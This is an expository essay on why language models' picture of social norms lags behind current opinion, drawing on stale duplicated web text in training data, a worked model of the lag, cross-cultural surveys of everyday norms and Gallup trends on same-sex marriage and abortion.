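RedPajama's training text included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model matched versions almost four years older. Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents came from versions before 2023. Most of these came through Common Crawl, the public web archive. Many websites copy Wikipedia articles and never update the copies, so a collection made in 2023 contains versions going back to 2016. FalconRW learned Wikipedia articles from such copies, although its developers had excluded Wikipedia itself.

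Developers try to remove repeated text, a step called deduplication, but Cheng and colleagues found that they miss a lot of it. Two versions of an article can differ by a few words or citation numbers and so pass as separate documents. In one dataset they found a surviving pair that differed only in spacing. Successful deduplication can also make matters worse. The developers of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff and no longer matched March 2020 sharply.

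The results were better for news. The models' perplexity on *New York Times* articles, which the newspaper publishes once and seldom rewrites, began to rise at about the point where their web data ended. Pages that people revise are harder, because the training data can contain both old and new versions. Advice about manners may be harder still. Wikipedia's editors at least replace outdated lines, but a 2009 column on wedding etiquette can stay online unchanged, with no newer version of the same page to contradict it. Cheng and colleagues tested no such text, and their models are several years old. They also could check their explanation only where developers had published the training data. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says that the team tried the method on closed models but could not verify the results.

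Some new web collections contain much more old text than others. *RefinedGAW* (2026) examined repeated collections of German academic websites and found that only 40.5% of the text on ordinary web pages was new to the archive in June 2025, down from 92.4% in February 2013. Some of that fall is expected because later collections have more predecessors to overlap with, and changes in which sites the crawler visited may also contribute. By contrast, *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) found that about 82% of the texts on South Slavic websites were new compared with a collection made two years earlier. University pages may last longer than the rest of the web. In both studies, "new" means that the crawler had not stored the text before, and someone may have written it long ago.

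### How far an average falls behind

Suppose, for illustration, that acceptance of some practice rises by 1.5 percentage points a year. Suppose each document in a model's training text reflects opinion in the year it was written, and the model's answer is a plain average over all the documents. Because the trend is steady, that average equals the level of acceptance at the documents' average date. If the documents are six years old on average, the model's figure is 1.5 × 6 = 9 points too low. When true acceptance is 55%, the model's figure would be 46%, which makes a majority look like a minority.

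Adding new text helps less than one might expect. Imagine that the developer refreshes the collection once a year. Text from the past year, with a mean age of half a year, makes up a share *f* of the refreshed collection. The rest is an even sample of the previous collection, which is now a year older. If *m* is the mean age after a refresh, it settles where

*m* = 0.5*f* + (1 − *f*)(*m* + 1)

Solving for *m* gives *m* = 1/*f* − 0.5. When new text makes up 10% of the collection each year, the mean age settles at 9.5 years and the gap at about 14 points. At 20%, the mean age settles at 4.5 years and the gap at about 7 points. A collection that starts with a mean age of six years and takes in 10% new text gets older, reaching 6.35 years after the first refresh, and then gradually rises towards 9.5.

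This arithmetic need not apply to the name of Japan's prime minister. Text that calls Ishiba the former prime minister, or Takaichi his successor, shows who came later, even if sentences with the older name outnumber it a hundred to one. Gordon and Van Durme make a similar point about American presidents. In 2013, a system should have put less trust in the claim that George Bush was president than its frequency in text suggested, because there was more recent text about Barack Obama. A mixture of old and new is also easier to notice in a name than in a percentage, since no name lies halfway between Ishiba and Takaichi, but a figure of 46% looks reasonable.

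Facts avoid this problem only if the model learns and uses such markers, which most norms lack. Even with facts, a model may fail to do so, as Dhingra and colleagues found when their model trained without dates spread its confidence over conflicting names.

Real models need not average so simply. Developers give some sources extra weight, as the Pile did with Wikipedia, and they could do the same for recent text. A model can also find clues to a document's age in its vocabulary and subject matter, even without a date label, and may draw more on newer text when a question mentions something recent. Some documents describe the trend ("support has grown every year since"), which a model could use to estimate the present level. If a norm changes abruptly, the average age of the text matters less than the share written before the change.

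A model's answer could also be ahead of general opinion instead of behind it. People who write a lot online are not representative of the population, and on some questions their views may have changed earlier. Old text would then pull the model's answer back towards general opinion, and the two errors could partly cancel.

### What document dates would add

If the problem is that norm statements lack dates, developers could attach each document's year during training, a method already used for facts. In the made-up example, a model could then learn a separate level of acceptance for each year. When asked about the present, it could rely mostly on the newest text. This would help even if nobody had announced the change.

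One practical obstacle is finding out when a text was written. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a dataset collected from the web in April 2019, notes that this date is often impossible to obtain. The study instead used the date when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first recorded each address. The Archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses and sometimes first saved a page many months after it appeared. By this estimate, 92% of the sampled text dated from 2011 to 2019, and some of the rest was 10 to 20 years older than the dataset. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used creation dates where a dataset had reliable ones, and estimated the others from web addresses.

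The date a page was collected is easy to get, but it can be years later than the date the page was written. *RedPajama* (2024) describes removing duplicates from one of its datasets by starting with the newest collection and working backwards. If a page from 2014 was still online unchanged in the newest collection, the copy that was kept would have the newest date.

Even an accurate date records only when someone wrote a sentence, not when the norm it describes began or ended. One report of the vote in Tokyo gives both the end of Ishiba's term and the start of Takaichi's. A 2015 column recommending a 15% tip shows only that its author thought 15% was right that year. The norm may have been thirty years old by then, or already in decline, and the author may have been repeating advice from an older book.

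Enough dated documents could show the year in which people stopped stating a norm, but reporting bias makes it unclear whether they also stopped believing in it. People stop writing "men should give up their seats to women" when they no longer believe it, but they also stop writing a rule down when everyone follows it without being told.

The people who write the text also change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared three large training datasets year by year and found that the number of distinct websites doubled in one and tripled in the other two in 2017, the year Common Crawl widened its coverage. A model trained with dates could easily learn the arrival of new sites as a change in what people find acceptable.

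Opinion surveys avoid several of these problems, because a survey result comes with a date, a population and a question. "In early 2018, 82% of married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home" is close to a dated fact, and a model can learn it as one. But the date is when opinion was measured, which may be long after it changed. Bursztyn and colleagues, who ran the 2018 survey, also found older figures from the Arab Barometer. In 2010 and 2011, 79% of Saudi men in the same age group had agreed when asked a similar question. Support was therefore already high by 2011, and neither survey shows when it first passed half.

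## Whose norm counts as the current one?

Bursztyn and colleagues found that young married Saudi men widely supported women working, but the finding applies only to those men. Their fathers, or Egyptian men of the same age, may have disagreed. A norm is current or outdated for a particular community, much as a prime minister holds office in a particular country. But people can ask "Is it rude to split the bill on a first date?" without saying which community they mean, whereas "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" includes the country.

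Communities also overlap, whereas countries mostly don't. A 24-year-old in Delaware lives in a state where people tip generously but belongs to a generation that seldom tips 20%. Her religion, her job and the friends she eats with may add other expectations, and nothing determines which of these groups sets the norm for her tip.

### An average that hides two changes

In a hypothetical country with two groups of equal size, acceptance of a practice rises from 40% to 60% in group A over ten years and falls from 60% to 40% in group B. The national average is 50% at both the start and the end. The majority view has reversed in both groups, but a developer who updates a model from national polls will see no change.

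A model that had learned each group's old figure would now be 20 points too low for A and 20 points too high for B. Applying the same correction to both groups doesn't help, because raising both figures improves the answer for A and worsens it for B. A more detailed national figure doesn't help either, since the split is 50 to 50 at both dates. The developer needs a breakdown that separates A from B. If A lives in cities and B in the countryside, and every age group is half urban, a breakdown by age will show 50% in every age group at both dates.

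An average can also move when nobody changes their mind. Suppose acceptance stays at 40% in group A and 60% in group B, while A shrinks from half of the population to 30%. The national figure rises from 50% to 54%, but updating a model with the new figure would not make it more accurate about either group. Real changes will seldom cancel exactly, as they do in the first example. They are more likely to cancel partly, which makes a change look smaller than it was.

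### Ninety societies

The best evidence on how well models tell communities' everyday manners apart at a single date comes from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations (arguing at a party, for example), from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

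Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each society would give each scenario. They asked each question five times, averaged the answers and compared them with the survey in two ways. To compare the size of the differences between societies, they divided the spread (standard deviation) of the model's estimates for each scenario by the spread of the survey averages. To compare the pattern, meaning which societies find a behaviour more acceptable and which less, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

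| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | Average correlation across societies | Average correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models made societies look far too similar, and they were often wrong about which ones were stricter. Random error in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues estimated that the models' spread across societies was 47% to 54% of the true spread and that the correlations were 0.26 to 0.40.

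The last column shows how well a model orders the 150 scenarios within one society, and those scores look excellent. But in *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the survey team reports that people in different cultures mostly agree about which behaviour suits which occasion. So a model that gave every society the same worldwide ranking could probably score well in that column, even if it had learned nothing specific to any of them.

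Accuracy varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All the models did better on behaviour that survey participants thought a critic would call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviour, though they are cautious because they had only 15 behaviours. That would fit the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described, since travellers write about where couples shouldn't kiss in public but hardly anyone writes about where it is acceptable to talk.

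The four models also rated the scenarios with no society named. For three of them, these answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia came first and the United States second. The United States ranked only between 40th and 81st of 90 for how typical it was of the models' estimates, so typicality does not explain the match. When the same answers were compared with what people in each society had told the survey, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th for closeness. A user who names no community therefore tends to get answers close to the model's estimate of American norms, which differs from what Americans report.

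In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking models in the local language raised the average correlation across societies slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. But a language is a poor guide to a community, because several communities may share it. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models recovered the differences between the two groups, whether asked in English or in Arabic.

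The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples are not nationally representative. The average participant was 28, and on average 70% of a society's participants were students. However, the society averages for values such as belief in God track those from representative surveys fairly well, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its match with the survey. The study also can't show whether the models lack knowledge of each society or fail to use what they have when asked for a number. In *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, a news article about a separate study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dolan (2026) reports a related error in broader moral values. The models in that study tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others.

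### Better than most people, in one country

The same research group has also published results that sound much more favourable. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that 555 Americans had rated in January 2023. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any participant's. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of participants.

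That comparison favoured the models, because they were estimating the average while the participants were giving their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defended it by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared standard more than a preference. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) later removed the problem by comparing six models' estimates with 320 people's estimates of the same American norms. The models still clearly beat the average person. Even when asked for a population average, people often gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour had to be either right or wrong.

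The American studies are consistent with the results from 90 societies. They tested whether a model can order and rate scenarios for one country, which models also do well elsewhere, not whether it knows how that country differs from others. Even on the first task, though, models don't match their American success in every society. In the larger study, Eriksson and colleagues also calculated the share of participants in each society who were further from their society's average than the model was. Across societies, this share averaged between 46% and 82%, depending on the model, but in each model's worst society it was between 2% and 17%.

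The models' errors about American norms were also alike. Participants rated reading in church at 6.43 on a scale from 0 to 9, probably with hymn books and scripture in mind. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that they have a norm right. Averaging people's estimates worked much better than averaging models' estimates, because people's mistakes differ from one another. Combining people's and models' estimates worked best.

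A national average, however accurate, may also fit some people in the country better than others. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, gave 11 models 400 rules of thumb about conduct and asked what share of people would agree with each. They compared the answers with those of 100 American annotators. Nine models were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those aged 30 to 39. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children. By income, eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and three to those earning under $30,000.

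With 100 annotators, some of these groups must have been small, and the models are now old. The annotators' agreement with each other is perhaps more telling. They live in one country and were estimating what others there would accept, yet they scored −0.03 on a standard measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The measure can also come out low when most answers fall into the same one or two categories. Galarnyk and colleagues took each group's most common answer as its norm, and they acknowledge that this hides disagreement. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) likewise found that human judgements vary within a culture and don't follow one fixed national label.

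### When a community has no settled norm

Groups A and B could be separate communities or parts of one community that disagrees about the norm. If they are regions that rarely mix, each may have its own norm. If their members work together and belong to the same families, the country may have no settled norm, even with the same percentages, because Bicchieri's definition requires enough people to believe that enough others expect them to follow the rule.

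Calling one position in a dispute outdated takes a side. If half of a community holds an older view and half holds a newer one, both views are current. Someone who calls the older view outdated is predicting that it will lose, or arguing that it should. The prediction could easily be wrong, since acceptance was rising in group A but falling in group B.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) measured how models handle disagreement. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas posted in the second half of 2024 on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For example, one poster could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but had two children to support. Other users gave about 32 judgements per dilemma on average.

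Models may have been trained on posts from the forum, and they tend to judge in the narrator's favour. Russo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma in neutral terms, and kept only the 7% of retellings that it never identified as coming from the forum. They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, and measured the gap between the share of human judgements and the share of model answers that rated the conduct acceptable.

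The gap between how often people and models gave a verdict was small where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, it reached about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a panel that mixed answers from all the models. If people split 50 to 50 on a dilemma, a 34-point gap means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would be 5 points off where 95% of people agree and 45 points off where 55% do. The result shows that models' answers are much more uniform than people's, which matters most where people disagree. It doesn't show that models reason badly about hard cases. In a close case, a user who asks once will usually get the model's most common verdict, with no sign that nearly half of the forum would have given the other one.

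The models' reasons were more uniform too. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 82% of mentions by models, compared with 35% for people. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's.

This uniformity is partly reversible. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with different sets of values, sampled from what people had mentioned on the same topic, the average gap fell from 22 points to 8. On 300 further dilemmas, it fell from 24 to 11. They also combined several sets of values into a single reply. In a test, 100 participants rated these replies as covering more points of view but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

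All the judgements come from one English-speaking forum over six months. The method therefore reproduces that forum's disagreements from 2024, and a developer would need new judgements to keep it current.

### Could a norm be just a fact about a population?

The difficulties so far might seem to come from careless labelling. "People accept X" is too vague to be definitely true or false, but "in 2026, 60% of group A accepted X" is not. On this view, a norm is an ordinary fact about a named population, so a developer should record the population and the date, as Wikidata records the terms of people who hold office, and then update the norm like any other fact.

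Bicchieri's definition supports this argument because it already consists of facts about what a population knows, prefers and believes. Giving each group its own row resolves the two-group example, because the row for A changes from 40% to 60% and the row for B from 60% to 40%. A model can also report a dispute without taking a side by giving the response distribution, such as "Half of this community accepts it."

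The number of rows might also be manageable. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a norm depends on how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive a society is to that kind. These three factors predicted 76% of the variance in norms across 19 contentious behaviours in 42 societies. If variation is that regular, a developer could estimate many norms that nobody has surveyed.

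For reported norms, this view seems right. A model that gives a survey figure with its population and date has given a complete and checkable answer. The remaining difficulties, cost and coverage, are practical. The survey of 90 societies had 13,500 combinations of society and scenario, with a median of 54 ratings for each. Splitting every society by sex and into four age bands would make 108,000 combinations, and a developer would need new figures every few years, which is expensive.

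Choosing a norm is harder when the model has to apply it than when it only has to report it. Suppose a user asks a model to make an email to her manager less blunt, and names no community. The model has to choose a level of bluntness, and even a complete table of norms would list hundreds of candidates without showing which one to use. Her country's average may fit neither her nor her manager. Her age group's norm may be wrong if her manager is 60, and the model would have to guess her age. Reporting that opinion is divided doesn't help, because she needs one email.

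Facts can also come without a label saying where they apply. The number to dial for an ambulance depends on the country, and a model can infer the country or ask. A caller is in only one country at a time, and the authorities there decide the number. No authority, however, decides which community's norms an email should follow, and its writer may want to follow her manager's, her own or neither. The model can ask her or state what it has assumed, and either would help with an email. But it applies norms in almost everything it writes and can't ask about each one.

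Whether a norm is out of date also depends on which community the model is judged against. If the model writes the email by a standard that group A has dropped and group B has adopted, the standard is outdated for A but current for B. A developer who wants to test for lag has to choose between the groups first.

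## Which norms change quickly, and which slowly?

Norms change at very different speeds, and the faster a norm changes, the further a model falls behind. Most everyday manners have barely changed in twenty years. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose by 44 percentage points in 26 years and has since begun to fall. Nearly all the evidence comes from repeated surveys, and much of it from one country.

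### Everyday manners

The survey of 90 societies repeated some questions that Michele Gelfand and colleagues had asked between 2000 and 2003 for *Differences between tight and loose cultures* (2011). Both surveys asked people to rate 12 behaviours in ten situations on a scale from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares the two sets of ratings in 22 societies. These behaviours changed most:

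| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 21 of 22 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 of 22 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 of 22 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 of 22 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 of 22 |

The other six behaviours, which include talking, singing and swearing, changed by less than 0.2. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that everyday norms changed little, though the small changes were very consistent across societies. Even the rating for crying, which changed most, rose by only about 0.025 of a step a year. A model whose training text was six years old on average would rate crying about 0.15 of a step too low, a difference no user would notice.

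Each figure averages ten situations, so it could hide a large change in one of them if the other nine changed little. The researchers adjusted their main analysis for age and gender, but the older and newer samples may differ in other ways. With only two dates, nobody can tell whether crying became more acceptable steadily, mostly in the last five years, or with a reversal along the way.

### Same-sex marriage and abortion

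Gallup, an American polling company, has asked about same-sex marriage and abortion for decades. The table's marriage figures come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) and the yearly results in Gallup (2025). The abortion figures, from Gallup (2026), combine the people who want abortion legal in all circumstances with those who want it legal in most.

| Year | Same-sex marriage should be legal | Abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances |
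|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | 38% |
| 2019 | 63% | 38% |
| 2020 | 67% | 43% |
| 2021 | 70% | 45% |
| 2022 | 71% | 53% |
| 2023 | 71% | 47% |
| 2024 | 69% | 51% |
| 2025 | 68% | 49% |
| 2026 | 65% | 48% |

Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 points a year until 2022, then fell from 71% to 65%. That fall is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Each poll of about 1,000 adults has a margin of error of four points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of error of about √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points.

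Other questions make the reversal more convincing. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, and was 62% in 2026. The General Social Survey, which has run since 1972 according to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025), shows a similar turn. The share who called sexual relations between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, then fell to 55% in 2024. Some of the recent movement may come from a change of method, because the pandemic forced the survey to replace most face-to-face interviews with online questionnaires in 2021.

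Gallup's abortion figure was the same in 2019 as in 1996. It then rose by 15 points in three years, seven of them by 2021 and eight between May 2021 and May 2022. Hogenboom-Jones (2026), in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, links the change to *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the case in which the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. A draft of the ruling leaked in May 2022, shortly before Gallup's interviews, though the first seven points of the rise came before the leak. Hogenboom-Jones writes that the shift has held steady since then, but support is now at 48%, closer to its 2021 level than to its 2022 peak.

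Attitudes to abortion and same-sex relations can also move in opposite directions. In the General Social Survey, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 56% in 2021 to 60% in 2024, while acceptance of same-sex relations fell. A developer who assumed a general trend towards permissiveness would have been wrong about same-sex relations.

National averages partly hide changes within parties. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democratic support stayed at 87%. On abortion, Hogenboom-Jones reports that 81% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans now call themselves pro-choice, shifts of 11 and five points respectively since 2021. But some people who disagreed with their party about abortion probably left it, which would widen the gap between the parties even if nobody changed their mind.

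### What people say and how they react

Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, compared what people say about social groups with how they react to them on a timed test. They used more than 7.1 million tests that Americans took on the public website Project Implicit between 2007 and 2020. The site measured explicit attitudes by asking people to rate their feelings about a group, and implicit attitudes by timing how quickly they sorted pictures and words when the group shared a response key with pleasant or unpleasant words.

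Explicit bias fell on all six subjects, by between 22% (age) and 98% (race). Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight. *Reducing anti-fat bias toward the self and others* also describes implicit bias about body weight as static since 2007. It notes that people who report little or no anti-fat bias may still show it on timed tests. Researchers attribute this difference partly to people knowing that others disapprove of open prejudice.

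A timed reaction isn't a social norm under Cristina Bicchieri's definition, because it involves no belief about what others do or expect. The ratings are closer to a norm, because they probably reflect what people feel free to admit as well as what they feel. If so, the norm against expressing some prejudices has spread faster than the prejudices have weakened. A model could then learn the newer norm from what people say openly and the older association from how they describe characters in stories. However, Charlesworth and Banaji did not study text, their participants were volunteers, and their data end before the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations.

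### Why some changes are slow and others sudden

Cohort replacement changes a population's average opinion as older generations die and younger ones take their place. Suppose people spend about 60 years as adults, so roughly one-sixtieth of the adult population is replaced each year. If 30% of those who die accepted some practice and 70% of those who reach adulthood accept it, acceptance rises by 40/60, or about 0.7, percentage points a year.

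Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.7 points a year. If a sixtieth of adults are replaced each year, cohort replacement could produce that rise by itself only if support were 1.7 × 60 = 102 points higher among the adults entering the population than among those leaving it, which is impossible. Many Americans must therefore have changed their minds, and they can change them back.

Young adults may change their opinions as they age, which would make the effect of cohort replacement harder to forecast. In April 2024, 76% of Americans under 30 thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases (Pew Research Center, 2024). By January 2026, the figure was 66% (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who turned 18 during those 21 months would make up only about 15% of the age group. If everyone else had kept their opinion, fewer than one in ten of these newcomers could have favoured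 legal abortion. Sampling error and changed minds probably each explain part of the drop.

A norm that depends on what people expect of each other can also stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). In each round, two members saw a picture of a face, suggested a name for it, and earned money if their names matched. Partners changed each round until the whole group used one name. The researchers then added people who always gave a different name and who made up 15% to 35% of a group. The old name survived when these people were less than about 25% of the group, but at about 25% or more, most or all of the group switched.

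Few people have strong views about what to call a stranger's face, and the participants had a financial reason to agree, so 25% is not a general threshold for social norms. Centola and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between settings. The experiment better shows how little warning there may be before a sudden change. A group with a minority just below the threshold behaves much like a group that will never change. The young Saudi men who underestimated each other's support for women working may also have been close to a change, since correcting the error changed what some of them did.

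A norm change is easiest to date when an institution decides it. In *The dynamics of norm change in the cultural evolution of language* (2018), Amato, Lacasa and colleagues traced 2,541 conventions of spelling and word choice through English and Spanish books published between 1800 and 2008. They found that the pattern of change depended on whether a formal institution, an informal authority such as a dictionary, or no authority guided it. When the Royal Spanish Academy changed an official spelling, the new form abruptly replaced the old one. Books probably exaggerate the speed, because editors correct spelling before publication and many writers may have kept the old spellings in their letters.

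For norms other than spelling, an institution's decision may provide a date without settling what people think. The US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision allowed states to ban abortion, yet support for legal abortion rose when the draft leaked. Opinion showed no visible jump after the court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. Gallup (2024) reports that 63% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in May 2015, 60% a year later and 63% the year after that.

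### Predicting which side gains support

If researchers could predict the direction of moral change, developers could correct an old figure without waiting for a new survey. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2019) proposed a theory that predicts this direction in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*. They argue that liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments about loyalty, authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. The side of a question with better arguments about harm and fairness should therefore gain support in both groups, and should gain it faster when its advantage is larger.

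They tested this on 44 years of American opinion polls and found that it predicted the direction and speed of change well. It fits the long rise in support for same-sex marriage, because opponents relied more on tradition and religion while supporters spoke of fairness. It also fits the flat trend in opinion on abortion before 2019, since each side can point to a serious harm.

The theory has done worse since then. It predicts that liberals and conservatives will both move towards supporting same-sex marriage, but since 2022 Republican support has fallen while Democratic support has not changed. A developer who extended the earlier trend of 1.7 points a year from 2022 would have forecast about 78% support in 2026, which is 13 points too high. Keeping the 2022 figure would have given an error of six points.

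A slowdown across many subjects raises the same problem. Gallup's 2025 review of its moral questions found that acceptance had stopped growing in many instances. Divorce, sex outside marriage and having a baby outside marriage had all become more acceptable since 2001, but acceptance had levelled off, with readings slightly below those of two or three years earlier. In 2026 Gallup again found that the general trend had largely levelled off. Strimling and colleagues' theory may still be right about the next thirty years, but it is little help in predicting the next three, which matter more for a model in use.

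Eriksson and colleagues tested a related idea on everyday manners. They expected norms to become more permissive overall and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, and both happened, although the overall shift was tiny. They also expected norms about vulgar behaviour to loosen, but those norms became stricter. They suggest that people increasingly see vulgarity as harming or offending others. That may be correct, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Using the theory to predict a norm requires knowing which kind of concern people will attach to the behaviour.

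### Six kinds of norm

The table combines these findings with some less certain judgements. Studies directly measured the speed of change for etiquette and contested moral opinions, and partly measured it for codified rules and shared prohibitions. The speed is inferred for preferred terms and new technology. None of the studies measured how easily people notice an outdated norm, so that whole column is inferred.

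| Kind of norm | Speed of change | Does a date exist? | How easily would people notice an outdated version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codified rules, such as laws and official spellings | Sudden, often after years without change | Yes, usually in the rule or an announcement | Easily, by checking the current text |
| Preferred terms, such as names for groups of people | Probably years to decades | Sometimes, when an organisation changes its usage | Easily for many people the term describes, less easily for others |
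| Etiquette | Very slow on average | Rarely | With difficulty, unless the advice is decades old |
| Norms for new technology | Probably fast at first | Usually only for the technology's release | With difficulty, because no settled standard exists |
| Contested moral opinions | From almost none to about 2 points a year, with occasional jumps and reversals | For surveys and court rulings, but seldom for the change itself | Only by comparison with a recent survey |
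| Widely shared prohibitions | Almost none | Rarely | Seldom an issue, because old answers remain correct |

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones. Codified rules and preferred terms are mostly explicit, while etiquette includes many implicit norms, so a change in etiquette is harder to write down, even for someone who has noticed it.

Poll questions provide dated evidence of changes in preferred terms. Gallup asked about the morality of "homosexual behavior" from 2001 to 2004 and "homosexual relations" from 2006 to 2008, and has since asked about "gay or lesbian relations". Gallup probably changed its wording some time after many gay people had come to prefer the newer words.

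Norms for new technology are the hardest to measure because there is no earlier data on them. The survey of 90 societies included mobile phone use, which Gelfand and colleagues' older study did not, so that behaviour has no figure from 2000 for comparison. By the time researchers have measured a new norm twice, its fastest period of change may be over. The same problem will arise with norms for recording meetings and sending AI-written messages.

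Gallup found that 89% of Americans considered extramarital affairs morally wrong in both 2025 and 2026, while acceptance of several less disputed practices fell. A single year is weak evidence that shared prohibitions last. The older comparison of manners is stronger evidence, since behaviour that people considered inappropriate around 2000 was still considered inappropriate in 2023. But prohibitions can collapse over longer periods. In 1973 very few Americans saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, so a list of settled prohibitions from that year would have included them.

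### Too fast for pretraining, or slow enough to ignore?

Some social norms change slowly enough for pretraining to track, so Wynn and colleagues (2026) overgeneralize when they argue that norms shift too fast for it. Everyday manners change so slowly that the several years between a training cutoff and a model's retirement hardly matter. Even support for same-sex marriage, which grew unusually fast for a moral opinion, rose only about three and a half points over two years, which is within the error of a typical poll.

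The claim that norms change faster than developers can collect text is more plausible for sudden changes. A model with a 2021 training cutoff would have been eight points too low on abortion by May 2022, possibly before its developer had finished testing it. New terms and technologies may also change this quickly, though nobody has measured their speed across many cases.

Periodic retraining is probably enough for norms that move slowly, such as manners and shared prohibitions. It works less well for contested opinions, because old text stays in the training data. With 10% new text a year, as in the earlier example, an opinion shift of 1.7 points a year would leave the model's figure about 16 points behind, however regularly the developer retrains it. Giving recent text more weight would reduce the gap, but the developer would first have to know that the opinion was moving.

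A reversal in opinion can also hide a model's lag. Suppose that in 2026 a model puts support for same-sex marriage at 67%, the figure from six years earlier, when the true figure is 65%. A tester would probably accept the two-point error and conclude that the model was up to date, even though support had risen to 71% and then fallen in the meantime. In 2016, a six-year lag would have made the model's answer far too low.

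Slow change is hard to detect even when it never reverses. If an opinion shifts by half a percentage point a year, it takes about 11 years before two typical Gallup polls can distinguish the change from chance. A developer who releases a new model every year and compares it with the last one will miss the change each time. Larger samples and longer series help, but they exist for few norms.

Waiting for a large change doesn't solve the problem, because it may be an error in one poll. In May 2026, acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours on Gallup's moral list was down 6 to 9 points from a year earlier, according to the Miami Herald, which describes the drops as statistically significant. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%, and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage from 67% to 58%. Americans may have become stricter, but the same respondents answered many of these questions,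 so an unusually strict sample would have lowered several results together. The 2027 poll will help show which explanation is right, but a developer who waits for it will have left the models unchanged for a year.

Long-running surveys have to choose between keeping old wording and updating it. The General Social Survey still asks about a man who "admits that he is a homosexual", in wording from around 1970. *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia* explains that the survey generally avoids new wording because small changes can affect the answers. Keeping the old wording makes results comparable across years, but the question sounds increasingly strange to respondents. Gallup updated its terms instead, and got 48% acceptance with the old wording in 2008 and 49% with the new in 2009. The change seems to have made little difference, but a single pair of readings can't rule out an effect of several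 points.

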